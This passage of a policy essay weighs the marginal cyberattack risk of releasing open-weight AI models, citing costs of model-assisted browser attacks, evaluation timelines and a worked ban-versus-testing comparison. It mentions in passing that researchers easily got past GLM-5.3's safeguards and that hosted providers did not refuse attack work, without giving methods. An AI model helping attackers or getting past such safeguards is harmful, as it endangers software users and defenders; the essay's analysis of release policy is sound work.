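The often-quoted price of $1,000 per attack excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox work, much of it on building a realistic test environment. It spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome browser, where every attack failed. Mozilla has since fixed a second flaw that the most recent Firefox attacks relied on. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall. Their main advice is to deliver fixes faster, which is cheaper than restricting a model.

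Withholding the weights might not have stopped these attacks either. Ament and colleagues paid for access to GLM-5.3 through hosted services, and no provider, including Z.ai itself, refused the work. A rule that only kept the weights private would still have let people buy access to the same capabilities. This supports Amodei's view that tests should cover closed models as well as open ones.

Open models have helped defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in, and Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier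 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as ransomware gangs can. They can both be right, but about different defenders, since a software company with its own security staff can start using a new model almost as soon as attackers do.

### The harm that one release adds

The marginal risk of a single release is the difference between two forecasts:

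marginal risk = expected harm if the model is released − expected harm if it is withheld

Suppose attackers using existing tools, including older open-weight models, cause $100 million of damage a month. Releasing a new model would raise this to $130 million, but another developer would publish an equally useful one in three months anyway. The marginal risk of the release is then $30 million a month for three months, or $90 million. The first $100 million a month doesn't affect the decision, because attackers would cause that damage either way.

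Most releases add little, because only about 7 percent of open-weight models beat every earlier one. An attacker who can download the best model for free gains nothing from the eleventh-best model, unless it is better in some other way.

It may be better at one dangerous skill, as GLM-5.3 was at cyberattacks. It may also be cheaper. AISI estimated that one run of a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could run it almost 39 times for the price of one GLM-5.2 run. Small models are another exception because they can run on private computers that no host or cloud company can watch. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models within a year.

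People also disagree about what to compare a release with. If a closed model has the same skill but its filters work, attackers can't use much of that skill, so an open-weight model that merely matches it adds a lot. The open release adds less if attackers can easily get past the filters or buy the same help from a careless host. Fasano and colleagues' result for Claude supports the first view, and Epoch AI's experience with GLM-5.3's providers supports the second.

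AI Frontiers argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that restrictions need firmer evidence than speculation about the future. That was reasonable at the time. The evidence on cyberattacks has since become much firmer, though nearly all of it comes from tests rather than recorded damage.

Delay can also reduce harm by giving defenders time. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. During this gap, defenders with access to the closed models can look for flaws before attackers have an open model of the same strength. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A rule that added three months to a five-month gap would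 give defenders 60 percent more time, though it would not help organisations that never install the fixes.

### A ban compared with testing

Suppose the leading open developers finish ten models in a year and one of them is dangerous. A ban delays each model by six months, by which time others have caught up. A testing rule delays each model by two weeks, or by the full six months if it fails the test. The test catches the dangerous model four times out of five and wrongly fails one of the nine harmless ones.

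| | Ban | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to harmless models, added together | 54 months | 10 months |
| Chance of stopping the dangerous release | 100% | 80% |

Testing leaves legitimate users without a harmless leading model for less than a fifth as long as a ban does, and it prevents four-fifths of the harm. The ban is better only if removing the remaining one-in-five chance of a dangerous release is worth more than 44 extra months without such a model. For that to be true, the dangerous release would have to do more harm than 220 months' use of the model does good. These numbers are invented, and both columns assume that developers obey. But they illustrate that someone who prefers a ban has to believe either that the tests miss a great deal or that one bad release would be catastrophic.

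Z.ai has already tried a delay of about this length. In August 2026 it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the case lent credibility to both sides of the debate. The delay did little harm to ordinary users and gave a few defenders a head start, but Z.ai then published a model whose safeguards Anthropic's researchers easily got past. Z.ai ran the process and made the final decision itself, so this was a much weaker check than a mandatory test that a model can fail.

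An independent test need not take much longer. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before the weights came out, though they based their overall cyber score on a single benchmark. CAISI published its fuller assessment of GLM-5.2 more than three weeks after release. Kimi K3 was Moonshot's best open-weight model for only 100 days, so a month of testing would have taken up almost a third of that time, and two weeks about a seventh.

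The cost matters less to the leading developers. Epoch AI's work on two browsers cost around $200,000, or 0.1 percent of the estimated $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model. The same bill would be prohibitive for a university group or a hobbyist, so a testing rule stays cheap only if it exempts most people who modify models.

AI Frontiers, which opposes restricting open models on weak evidence, accepts that governments could require outside evaluation before release and a documented decision that takes foreseeable risks into account. Amodei's proposal is similar, but AI Frontiers would leave the release decision to the developer. They disagree more sharply about what should happen when a model fails the evaluation. AI Frontiers would allow a restriction only if the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure can reduce it, and it puts the burden of proof on the regulator.

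That burden is easier to meet for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because there are few public test results on biological weapons for the leading open-weight models. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its cyber tests. Yet a ban is easiest to defend in biology, if Amodei is right that a capable model could help someone start a pandemic long before anyone could distribute a vaccine. By contrast, companies can repair a browser in days, and Mozilla and Google now update theirs every week.
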